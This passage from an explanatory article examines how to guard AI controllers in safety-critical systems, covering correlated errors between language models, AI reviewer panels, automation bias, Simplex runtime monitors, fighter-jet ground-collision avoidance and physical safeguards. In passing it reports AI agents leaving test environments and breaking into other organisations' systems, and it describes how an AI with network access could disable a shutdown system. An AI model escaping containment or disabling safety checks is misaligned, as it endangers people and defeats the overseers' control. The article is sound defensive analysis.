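Models made more similar errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. This is a problem for engineers, who would naturally choose the two best models available. Part of the agreement may be harmless. Good models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors fall on questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. If the answer key contains mistakes, two good models that both answer correctly will also be counted as sharing an error.

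Kim and colleagues then used one model to grade others. It overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it made the same mistake. Knight and Leveson had warned about a similar shortcut in the 1980s, when some engineers proposed testing safety software by running two versions and assuming that matching outputs were correct.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how different the models were in two ways. The first measure compared the meaning of the answers. The second used a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes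 less space than compressing them separately. Tieman and Markou removed the part of this reduction that came only from how often each model used particular characters.

They then tested the models on ten other sets of questions with definite answers. They scored shared errors so that 0 was the level expected by chance and 1 was the maximum. Pairs with the most similar patterns averaged 0.167, and pairs with the least similar patterns averaged 0.086. Differences in meaning barely affected the score, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139. After the researchers allowed for accuracy and meaning, the correlation between differing patterns and shared errors was −0.216, and was negative on all ten sets.

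Two models that word their conclusions differently, or even disagree on open questions, may therefore still make the same errors. The compression test could help engineers choose between models without access to their internal workings. However, the relationship is fairly weak, and Tieman and Markou have not tested whether picking dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

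Results from everyday calculations look more encouraging at first. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) gave 500 problems to five models current in October 2025. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, whose online calculators supplied the correct answers. The models solved between 45 and 63 percent of the problems. The correlation between any two models' successes and failures ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, where 1 would mean that they always succeeded and failed on the same problems. The researchers conclude that the models partly complement each other and that combining them could make a system more robust.

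But even the lowest of these correlations, 0.38 between ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, makes shared failures considerably more common. ChatGPT-5 got 51 percent of problems wrong and Gemini got 37 percent wrong. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 19 percent of problems, but the correlation implies that both failed on about 28 percent. When Gemini was wrong, ChatGPT was also wrong about three times out of four.

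The effect is much stronger for rare failures. If two checkers each fail one time in 100 with a correlation of 0.38, the second fails about 39 percent of the time when the first has failed. Adding the second checker would then reduce accidents by a factor of less than three, instead of the 100 expected if the two failed independently. The correlation works much like the beta factor for identical channels. It may differ between rare, dangerous errors and calculations that models get wrong half the time, so an engineer would have to measure it for the specific job.

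### Panels of AI reviewers

In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) propose that several AI reviewers vote on an AI's actions before they take effect. The proposal is for cloud computing, where an AI agent might delete the only usable backup of a database because it misunderstood a folder's name. The reviewers run on different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They can read the evidence but cannot change anything. Riskier actions need more reviewers and stronger agreement, and a confident objection from certain reviewers blocks the action outright.

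He and Yu tested a prototype on made-up scenarios, some modelled on public incidents. The prototype approved 0.3 percent of unsafe actions, compared with 18.5 percent when the AI reviewed its own proposals and 21.0 percent when a panel of copies of one model reviewed them. This is strong evidence against using copies of a model to check each other.

The 0.3 percent figure is less reliable because it corresponds to about two approvals in 600 trials, which were five repetitions of only 120 scenarios. The researchers set the panel's weights and thresholds using other scenarios from the same collection, so the panel may do worse on unfamiliar problems. Using different models also only partly explains the panel's success. When the reviewers kept their different models but lost their specialised roles, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8 percent. In a simulation where the reviewers' failures were fully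 correlated, the rate was 8.4 percent.

The panel's reviewers all judge the action from the first AI's account of the evidence and system data that the control software collected, so an error in that shared information would not show up in their votes. An attacker could feed them false measurements, as He and Yu acknowledge. On the column, seven reviewers relying on one stuck pressure sensor would all approve more heat. The researchers did not test the panels on physical plants. The panels typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds to decide, which might be fast enough for a slow-heating vessel but not for a car.

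Panels also affect availability, because they sometimes reject safe actions. This one wrongly rejected 3.1 percent of them, compared with 8.7 percent when the AI reviewed itself. A wrong rejection usually means a delay for a cloud service, but it can be dangerous in a system that has to keep acting.

### People working alongside AI

A person might be a better partner for an AI than another AI, because people learn differently and from different experience. There is a little evidence that people are more varied. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett's finding that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. This diversity is useful only if people form their own judgement, which depends on how they work with the AI.

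The large Swedish MASAI trial tested the use of AI alongside radiologists in breast cancer screening. In standard double reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram. In the trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University.

Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They focused on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or double reading (HealthDay, 2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without,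 which the news site ecancer describes as a 12 percent reduction. But these rates work out at roughly 82 cancers against 93, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. It is safer to conclude that AI-supported screening is not meaningfully worse than double reading, which is what the researchers designed the trial to test.

AI-supported screening may well be better in other ways. Earlier analyses of the trial found 29 percent more cancers at screening and 44 percent less reading work for radiologists, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer in both groups, according to the clinical reference service epocrates, so the extra detections did not come from recalling more healthy women.

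These results show that an AI and a radiologist can replace two radiologists without loss, at least while the AI works properly. They don't show that the AI and the radiologist fail independently, because the radiologists could see the AI's marks. The trial also didn't test what happens when the AI gets worse, for example after a hospital buys a new type of scanner. A clinic that reduced its staff to match the lighter workload and then lost the AI would be short-staffed, with about 79 percent more reading than its staff were used to.

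Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers can measure it by mixing wrong suggestions with right ones and checking whether people who see the wrong ones make more mistakes than people who work unaided. The danger arises partly because suggestions affect where people look. A radiologist looks closely at a spot the software has marked, but may look less carefully at the whole image if it has no marks.

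Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 10 percent of cancers. With the AI's marks on the screen, the radiologist confirms every cancer that the AI has marked but misses half of those it has not. Alternatively, the radiologist makes a judgement before seeing any marks, and the clinic recalls the woman if either the radiologist or the AI suspects cancer. If the AI's misses are unrelated to the radiologist's own, the share of cancers missed would be:

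| Arrangement | AI misses 10% of cancers | AI misses 40% of cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 10% | 10% |
| Radiologist sees the AI's marks first | 5% | 20% |
| Radiologist judges first | 1% | 4% |

The numbers are invented to illustrate how AI support can improve results while weakening the backup. Showing the AI's marks first halves the missed cancers when the AI is good but doubles them when it is poor, because the radiologist has come to rely on marks that are no longer reliable. Having the radiologist judge before seeing the marks is better in both cases, though it takes more of the radiologist's time and will cause more false alarms, since either the radiologist or the AI can raise one.

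The same applies in a control room. During the six months when operators at Yokkaichi typed in the AI's recommendations, they saw each proposal before making their own decision. They could reject an obviously bad one, but their acceptance was weaker evidence than if they had chosen their own settings first and then compared. According to He and Yu, people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour also begin to approve them carelessly. They did not test this on anyone, but the effect would make a person least attentive when the AI has been reliable for a long time.

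### When a second AI or a person adds a layer

A backup can be useful without being fully independent if engineers know how often it fails when the AI has failed. They can measure this by collecting cases that the AI got wrong and giving them to the backup without the AI's answer. If the backup handles 30 such cases without a failure, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than about one in ten. They would learn much less from thousands of ordinary cases, because most would be easy for both the AI and the backup.

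The cases have to resemble future failures. A good AI may take years to produce 30 serious errors, so engineers will need to create some in a simulator, which will contain only the dangers they thought to include. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that the most demanding systems require.

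Engineers also have to decide what happens when the AI and its backup disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system near Gothenburg that ran two programs in parallel and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and a lasting disagreement disconnected the system because the crew could land safely without it. Neither design required knowing which program was right, and only an error that both programs made in the same way could go undetected. The drawback was that service was lost whenever either program made a mistake. Where stopping is unsafe, the system needs a third source to compare or a fixed rule about which one to follow, and it will then act on any error the majority shares.

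For the column, a different model with its own sensors might count as partial protection against the AI's mistakes, but only to the extent supported by its record in cases where the AI failed. An operator can provide a layer of protection if a separate gauge triggers the alarm and the operator has time to judge the reading before consulting the AI, then shut off the steam. An operator who only approves the AI's proposals, relying on the AI's own information about the column, will probably miss the errors that matter most.

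## Simple monitors that hand control to a verified backup

A second AI may make the same mistakes as the first, and a person may rely on the AI too much to notice them. Runtime assurance instead checks the AI with software simple enough for engineers to verify. In designs such as those Winther and Fredriksen describe, a monitor hands control from the AI to a backup controller before the system becomes unsafe.

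The approach began with the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. Its original purpose was to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). A simple, trusted controller stood ready to take over if the new one misbehaved. The new controller can also be an AI. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still recommend a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*.

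### One control cycle

A controller repeats the same loop many times a second: it reads the sensors, chooses an action and carries it out. Runtime assurance adds a check to every cycle:

1. The AI proposes an action, such as accelerating.
2. The monitor predicts the state of the system after one cycle of that action.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe from there.
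4. If it could, the system carries out the AI's action. If not, the backup takes control at once.

The monitor checks what the backup can do, not whether the AI has a good plan. If the AI is driving fast towards a wall and the backup can only brake, the monitor has to switch to the backup while braking will still work, even though the AI might be planning to steer around the wall.

A state is recoverable if the backup, starting from it, can keep the system out of danger from then on. Let R be the set of all recoverable states, x the current state, u the AI's proposed action and f(x, u) the state one cycle later. The monitor allows the action only if

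f(x, u) is in R

If wind or some other disturbance could change the outcome, every outcome that the engineers consider possible has to be in R.

A system that starts in R stays there, however bad the AI's proposals are. If the monitor allows an action, it has checked that the next state is in R. If it refuses, the system is still in R, and the backup can keep it there. *Synergistic Simplex* gives a formal proof for its own design, based on three assumptions: the check never passes an unsafe action, the backup always has a safe action that keeps the system in R, and the system stays within the conditions the check was designed for. When runtime assurance fails, it is usually because one of these assumptions is false.

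Engineers can rarely calculate R exactly, so they use a smaller set that they believe lies inside it. A set that is much too small reduces availability because the monitor switches to the backup unnecessarily, but the system is no longer safe if the set includes a state that the backup cannot handle.

### What a braking monitor needs to know

Suppose a car's backup can only brake in a straight line, and a stationary object blocks the road. The car keeps its speed v for a delay t while the monitor detects the object and the brakes respond. It then slows at a steady rate a. To stop in time, it needs a clear distance of

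vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 10 m during the delay and 33 m while braking, or about 43 m in total. On a slippery road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs about 77 m to stop.

Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and the object is 46 m away on a dry road. If the AI proposes to hold its speed, the car will be 44 m away after one cycle and will need 43.3 m to stop, so the monitor allows it. If the AI proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s², the car will be about 44 m away but moving at 20.3 m/s, and will need 44.5 m to stop, so the monitor rejects the action and the backup brakes.

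The monitor's sensors therefore limit how fast the car can safely go:

| Braking | Distance needed at 20 m/s | Highest safe speed if the monitor can see 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 43 m | 21.7 m/s (78 km/h) |
| 3 m/s² | 77 m | 15.9 m/s (57 km/h) |

The range also depends on the object's height. Perception Simplex, an earlier system from some of the *Synergistic Simplex* researchers, detects obstacles by applying geometric rules to lidar measurements, without a learned model. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the lidar and the detection program, so the guarantee covers low objects only at close range. Engineers have to choose the smallest object that the car must stop for, find the distance within which its detection is guaranteed, and limit the car's speed so that it can stop within that distance. The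 monitor may not detect smaller objects until the car is too close to stop.

Small measurement errors also matter. If the speed sensor reads 19 m/s when the car is doing 20, the monitor calculates a stopping distance of 39.6 m instead of 43.3 m. If it brakes only when the object is 39.6 m away, the car will hit the object at nearly 7 m/s.

Overestimating the road's grip is worse. If the monitor calculates stopping distance using a deceleration of 6 m/s² but the road allows only 3 m/s², a car that starts its emergency stop 43 m from an object will hit it at about 14 m/s (51 km/h), even though the monitor and brakes both work as designed.

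An AI could estimate the grip between the tyres and the road, and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty is too high, the car can use a worst-case value instead. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) points out that this requires trustworthy uncertainty estimates, which an AI may not give on unfamiliar roads. If the AI is confident but wrong, the car won't switch to the worst-case value. Always assuming the worst case is safer, but the car would then need 77 m of clear road at 20 m/s even in dry weather, and the monitor would often brake unnecessarily.

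The calculation also assumes that the object stays still. The car takes 3.8 seconds to stop on a dry road. In that time, an oncoming car at 20 m/s would travel another 77 m, and it could still hit the stopped car.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching from the AI to full braking is abrupt, especially if the AI's proposal was only slightly too fast. A command filter instead chooses the action u closest to the AI's proposal that keeps f(x, u) in R. With the object 46 m away, the filter would reduce the proposed acceleration from 3 to about 1.7 m/s², the most that leaves the car able to stop. It would tighten the limit in later cycles until the car had to brake.

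Filters keep more of the AI's performance than switches do, because the AI still makes most of the decision. But a filter has to search for a suitable action in every cycle, while a switch only makes a yes-or-no decision. A filter may also let a faulty AI hold the system at the edge of R for long periods, where a small error in the speed or the road estimate does the most harm. Engineers can reduce this risk by leaving a margin and recording how often the filter intervenes. Constant corrections probably mean the AI is faulty, even if the system hasn't failed yet.

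### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two working systems. In the first, a motor turned a horizontal arm to balance a pole hinged to the arm's end. A small neural network trained in a simulator normally controlled the motor, and a standard linear controller was the backup.

The researchers described the system by a list x of four numbers: the angles of the arm and pole, and how fast each was changing. They then looked for the largest ellipsoid of states from which the backup could bring the pole upright again:

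xᵀPx < 1

The matrix P sets the shape of the ellipsoid. The left-hand side is an index of instability, which is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the boundary. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until the index dropped below 0.1. Without this gap between the two thresholds, control could have switched rapidly back and forth near the boundary.

In one test, a hard push caused the neural network to drive the pole towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pole, and the network resumed control. The monitor also checked that the network was still sending fresh commands, so it could respond if they stopped arriving in time.

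This monitor omitted an important part of the method, predicting the next state. It checked only the current one, so a bad command could have pushed the pole from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state in a single cycle. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction. They left it out because a command from the network could take up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle, and because they thought the ellipsoid was conservative enough. When they varied the parameters of their model by 5 percent and sampled the ellipsoid's boundary, they found no state that the backup could not recover. They never saw the problem in their experiments either, but these tests do not provide the proof that runtime assurance is supposed to give.

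The second system was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a corridor about 20 m long. Its monitor used lidar to define three zones around obstacles. It limited the rover to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the innermost zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the AI could drive again. The monitor acts as a simple filter in the outer two zones and as a switch in the innermost one.

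The researchers had the rover drive towards an obstacle at about 3 m/s, its top speed, to check that the zones left enough room to brake. They also threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, they simulated an attack that doubled the speeds the AI requested. The rover weaved more and came closer to the walls, but the monitor slowed it down, and it reached the end of the corridor.

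A hypervisor, which divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, kept the AI apart from the monitor and the backup to stop an attack from spreading. Only the AI's virtual machine had internet access. Running all three on one chip saves space and power, but a failure of the chip or its power supply could still disable them all.

The rover also shows how engineers can weaken a monitor to avoid needless stops. Because the corridor was only about 2 m wide, Nesti and colleagues made the side zones smaller than the frontal ones. They judged this safe because the AI could not normally request more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover did not crash in the one run they report, which is little evidence that the side zones would be large enough at higher speeds.

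### Letting the monitor use the AI's outputs

A monitor with little information has to be cautious. Perception Simplex detects that an obstacle is nearby but not which lane it is in, so it may stop the car for a vehicle parked safely to the side. The AI detects the lanes, but safety standards normally forbid the monitor to use that information, because an error by the AI could then disable the check meant to catch it.

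*Synergistic Simplex* sets out when engineers can relax this rule. It starts with a map of which programs depend on which others. If the monitor guards against errors in the AI's obstacle detection, there are three cases:

- **Independent outputs.** The monitor may use the AI's lane detection if neither lane nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. An error in obstacle detection alone then cannot reach the monitor.
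- **Upstream outputs.** The monitor may not use information that also feeds into obstacle detection, because one error could make both the detector and the monitor fail.
- **Downstream outputs.** The design excludes information calculated from the detected obstacles, because it would create a loop that the proof does not cover.

Under these conditions the car keeps its original guarantee that the monitor prevents a collision if obstacle detection fails but everything else works. With the lane information, the monitor brakes hard for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away.

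In driving simulator tests, the AI failed to detect a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the AI alone crashed in all ten runs, while Perception Simplex and the new design both stopped in all ten. When the obstacle was in the next lane, Perception Simplex completed only one run in ten because it kept stopping unnecessarily. The new design completed seven, with no collisions. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but ten runs of one simple scene are weak evidence of how the design would perform on ordinary roads. The tests had clear weather, good road surfaces and no traffic, and assumed that the sensors never failed.

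The monitor can also send information to the AI. If the AI proposes an unsafe action, the monitor can report which limit the action breaks and request another. It then checks the new action, and the backup takes over if that is also unsafe. In a separate simulator, cars with this link from monitor to AI got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. The researchers have not yet tested it together with the link from AI to monitor in one car.

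The guarantee is limited because its proof treats lane and obstacle detection as independent on the grounds that neither uses the other's result. Both came from a single neural network using the same camera and lidar, so fog or a confusing scene could mislead both. The monitor might then detect an obstacle ahead but place it in the next lane, and only slow the vehicle when Perception Simplex would have stopped it.

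*Synergistic Simplex* calculates this extra risk. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error causes an unsafe action, f₂ the chance that an obstacle error does so when nothing catches it, and f₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the monitor. If lane and obstacle detection have both failed, the chance of an unsafe action is:

- with the AI alone: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂
- with Perception Simplex: f₁
- with the new design: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

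If all three chances were 0.5, the results would be 0.75, 0.5 and about 0.63. The researchers consider the increase acceptable because a car that has lost track of its lane is already in danger, whatever the monitor does. This is reasonable if lane detection is very reliable and rarely fails together with obstacle detection.

### Recognising failures on an aircraft

A monitor that checks for obstacles has one well-defined danger to look for. An AI on an aircraft may have a much wider job, with more ways to go wrong. Fenn and colleagues, who work in aerospace and university research, compared several ways of building an aircraft system around an AI that engineers don't fully trust:

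| Design | Response to an AI failure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | The monitor disconnects the AI | The aircraft must be able to do without the function |
| Backup alone | The AI reports its own failure and the backup takes over | The AI may not know that it has failed |
| Monitor and backup | The monitor switches to the backup | The monitor must recognise every dangerous failure |
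| Value overriding | A worst-case value replaces an uncertain estimate | The AI may be wrong but confident |
| Function modification | A fixed rule adjusts the output, for example by enlarging the box around a detected object | The rule cannot add an object that the AI missed |

Runtime assurance combines a monitor and a backup. Fenn and colleagues say there is compelling evidence that it works well in aviation, but they doubt that engineers can always build a suitable monitor for an AI. For example, a monitor might check whether a camera image differs from the AI's training images. Many such monitors are themselves learned models, which engineers must also verify. Other failures occur on images that look ordinary, and engineers cannot write rules for failures they have not anticipated.

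Certification also requires more than the basic theory of Simplex, so a proof that the system stays safe however badly the AI behaves may not be enough to certify the AI. Aviation grades the rigour of software development from level A (highest) to level E. Under current practice, if the monitor and backup are built to level A, the complex function they protect need only meet level C. But there is no agreed way to show that an AI meets even level C. Engineers must also show that the monitor detects every failure condition of the AI in all operating conditions, and that no failure of the AI can disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think isolation might meet the last requirement but are unsure whether the rest is feasible.

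Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, suggests a way around part of this problem in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*. Several small monitors could check the AI's behaviour against written safety rules, such as those in flying manuals and highway codes, instead of looking for errors inside the AI. Checking a task is much easier than doing it, because a monitor can detect that something is blocking a lane without being able to drive down it. Rushby thinks such monitors would "surely" have prevented several fatal crashes, including one in 2018 in which an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman crossing the road with a bicycle. But he presents no experiment and says the idea needs practical investigation.

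Even a simple rule needs reliable information about the situation. A monitor can't check whether an aircraft's wheels should be down unless it can detect whether the aircraft is landing. Giving the monitor its own sensors protects it from faults in the AI's sensors, but Fenn and colleagues cite an argument for using the AI's sensors because they may be better. Rushby suggests that the monitor could interpret data from the same sensors in a different and simpler way, though a failed sensor could still give both the AI and the monitor wrong information.

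### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

Evidence from service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which pulls a fighter jet up when it is about to fly into the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop it, the system uses satellite positioning and a digital map to check the terrain along the aircraft's projected path, and starts the recovery at the last instant. Air Force Materiel Command's *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* uses Auto GCAS to illustrate the method. Auto GCAS usually protects against human error, so it monitors a pilot instead of an AI. The recoverable states are those from which an automatic pull-up will still clear the ground.

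Pilots who are distracted, disoriented or unconscious can fly into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes an F-16 trainee who survived after losing consciousness from the forces of a manoeuvre.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory's 2021 release, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, gave totals of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. In May 2026, Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* reported that work to expand and upgrade the system was under way, but gave no newer total.

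These cases are good evidence that a simple monitor and backup can save lives over years of real use, but weaker evidence of how often the system works, because a count of successes leaves out cases where it acted too late or not at all. Successes can also be hard to count. The Air Force Safety Center credits the F-22's version of the software, which is different, with three saves, but the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, accepts only one as definite, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*.

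Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If the tests resembled real emergencies and each pull-up was an independent trial, they show with 95 percent confidence that the system fails less than about once in 560 attempts. They are weaker evidence about errors in the terrain map, which could affect every flight over the same place.

Acting at the last instant keeps the system from interfering when a pilot flies low on purpose, but it leaves little room for error in the aircraft's position or the map. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, a NASA project manager who worked on the technology says fighter pilots once resisted it. The article does not give their reasons, but a sudden, unnecessary pull-up could put a pilot in danger. Rushby likewise calls false alarms a danger as well as a nuisance.

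A monitor that runs many times a second needs an extremely low false alarm rate to be tolerable. If a car's monitor runs ten times a second and wrongly rejects one safe action in 10,000, the car will brake for no reason about every 17 minutes. An annoyed driver may switch the monitor off. If it is off for one drive in ten, it will miss about one emergency in ten, however well it works when on. Reducing false alarms can therefore make a monitor safer in practice, even if engineers have to accept slightly smaller safety margins to do it.

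### When every action is safe but the trip fails

An AI can fail at its task even when a monitor prevents accidents. On the distillation column, an AI could keep the pressure low while producing butadiene that is too impure to sell. Tsai and Hariri studied the same problem in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), using a simulated vehicle that had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its destination on limited fuel.

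They inserted faults into the vehicle's high-level commands, such as instructions that made it skip a checkpoint or waste too much of its budget. Each command could be safe for the next few seconds but make the trip impossible to complete. They compared monitors over 108 simulated trips each. With no monitor, 44 percent of trips succeeded. The success rate was the same with a conventional Simplex monitor, which detected none of the mission faults because it checked only whether the vehicle was driving safely.

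Tsai and Hariri's own monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the vehicle would become unsafe or unable to finish the trip. This raised the success rate to 73 percent and cut the share of trips that entered a restricted area from 31 to 15 percent. In a smaller test with a learned driving program in control, success rose from 28 to 75 percent. The success rate was 52 percent when the monitor predicted one step ahead and 72 percent when it predicted four, but predicting eight gave almost no further improvement. On trips without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1 and 11 percent of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted.

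The vehicle still failed on 30 trips. In all of them, the backup had taken over but could not save the trip, and in 24 the vehicle also broke safe-driving limits, such as the minimum distance from others. The backup could only stay in its lane and slow down, which was often not enough in heavy traffic. Tsai and Hariri suggest giving the vehicle a stronger backup and a way to plan a new route. Better detection would have helped less, since the monitor detected the problem late or not at all in only 9 of the 30 failures.

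These results also show why engineers have to calculate the recoverable states for the specific backup they have. Slowing down, for example, is safe only if the vehicles behind have room to slow down too. If engineers have not done this calculation, the monitor may hand control from a capable AI to a backup that has no safe action available.

Sometimes a controller has no fully safe action. Rushby gives the example of the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, for which he says there was "no truly safe way to fly". Pilots in that situation have instructions to hold the aircraft's pitch and engine thrust steady, and he thinks automation could do the same instead of leaving the problem to the crew. He adds that such a mode must not become an excuse for poor design or switch on by accident. The mode would also need a different kind of safety argument, because a monitor can't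 keep an aircraft in a recoverable state it has already left.

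## Safeguards that contain no AI

A runtime monitor is software, so it depends on a computer and sensors that can fail along with the AI's. Many older safeguards act more directly on the physical process. An unfamiliar situation that causes the AI to make errors does not affect a spring or a steel block. These devices can still fail together with the AI, but usually for ordinary reasons, such as a blocked pipe or a careless repair.

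### How the devices work

In a spring-loaded relief valve, a spring presses a disc over an opening in the vessel. The vapour pushes back with a force equal to its pressure times the area of the opening. If the opening is 20 cm² and the valve must open at 10 bar above atmospheric pressure, the spring has to push with a force of about 2,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 200 kg.

The valve needs no power or signal, but it needs a clear path for the vapour. Butadiene can form a solid polymer that blocks pipes. A plug below the valve could keep it shut, and a plug in the pressure sensor's connection could hold the reading at normal, so the same kind of deposit might defeat the AI, the shutdown system and the valve. The valve's opening must also be large enough to release the vapour. Engineers size it for the most vapour they expect the column to produce, so if an AI later runs the plant much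 harder than they planned for, the pressure may keep rising after the valve opens.

A mechanical stop is a block that keeps a part from moving too far. A collar on the stem of the column's steam valve could keep the valve from opening more than 60 percent, whatever the AI commands. The stop has no sensor and is always in effect, but it can't adapt. If the cooling water fails, a valve that is 60 percent open may let in far too much steam.

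A fuse is a thin strip of metal that melts when too much current flows through it. Doubling the current quadruples the heat. A fuse protects against an overload but not against a motor that turns the wrong way at a normal current.

In a hardwired interlock, power reaches a machine only through a set of switches, and each switch closes only when some condition holds, such as a door being shut. Designers normally arrange the circuit so that a broken wire also stops the machine. If the switches instead send signals to a computer that controls whether the machine stops, the interlock depends on software.

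An emergency stop button cuts the power and stays pressed until someone resets it. It works only if someone notices the danger in time and presses it. If operators learn about dangerous pressure only from the AI's screen, their decision to press the button depends on the AI's information, even though the button is wired separately from the AI.

A safety instrumented system, like the column's shutdown system, has its own sensors, logic unit and valves. The logic is often a short, fixed computer program. For example, if the pressure passes a limit, the system cuts the power to a valve, and a spring closes it. Safety instrumented systems are the most versatile of these safeguards, but they also have the most parts that they might share with the AI.

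| Device | What it needs in order to act | What could disable it along with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Pressure, a clear path, a correct spring setting | A deposit that also blocks the AI's sensor |
| Mechanical stop | Enough strength and the right position | A design error about how much heat is safe |
| Fuse | Excess current | A repair that fits the wrong fuse and damages the AI's wiring |
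| Hardwired interlock | Working switches and wiring | A stuck switch that also informs the AI |
| Emergency stop | A person who sees the danger | False information from the AI |
| Safety instrumented system | A sensor, a logic unit and a valve | A shared sensor, valve or network |

Maintenance is more likely than a power cut to make several of these devices fail together, because most of them either need no power or stop the machine when they lose it. Suppose a technician calibrates every pressure instrument at the plant against one test gauge that reads low. The AI's sensor and the shutdown system's sensor will then both read low, and if the workshop sets the relief valve with the same gauge, the valve will open late. Using different gauges, or servicing the devices at different times, removes most of this risk.

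### Devices that an AI can reach over a network

A shutdown system with its own sensor, valve and power supply is still not independent if the AI can send it commands. An AI that can raise the pressure limit, silence an alarm or put the shutdown system into test mode can disable it. This could happen through a mistake, a bad instruction or an attacker who has taken over the AI's access.

Attackers have already hacked a safety system that contained no AI. In 2017, they installed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but someone had left it in the programming position. Staff discovered the attack after the controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant.

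Restricting the AI's permissions helps, but permissions are also software. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

Even a very rare event of this kind matters. Suppose that once in 1,000 years, a fault or an intruder in the AI's computer both overheats the column and disables the shutdown system. If the operator fails one time in 10 and the relief valve one time in 100, these events alone would burst the vessel once in a million years, doubling the accident frequency calculated earlier. If the same fault also silences the operator's alarm, the vessel would burst once in 100,000 years.

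Engineers can let the AI read the shutdown system's measurements through a link that can physically carry data only one way. They can also require someone to turn a key at the device before anyone can change its settings. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI company's platform for engineering and operations. It argues that controlling an AI has to mean "a check that can refuse an action" rather than an instruction to be careful. A relief valve meets that test completely because nobody can send it a message.

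### The Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing physical safeguards is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from public documents, and *Medical Devices* (Leveson, 1995) retells them.

The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current because a metal filter that evened out the beam also absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right parts into place for each type of treatment. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

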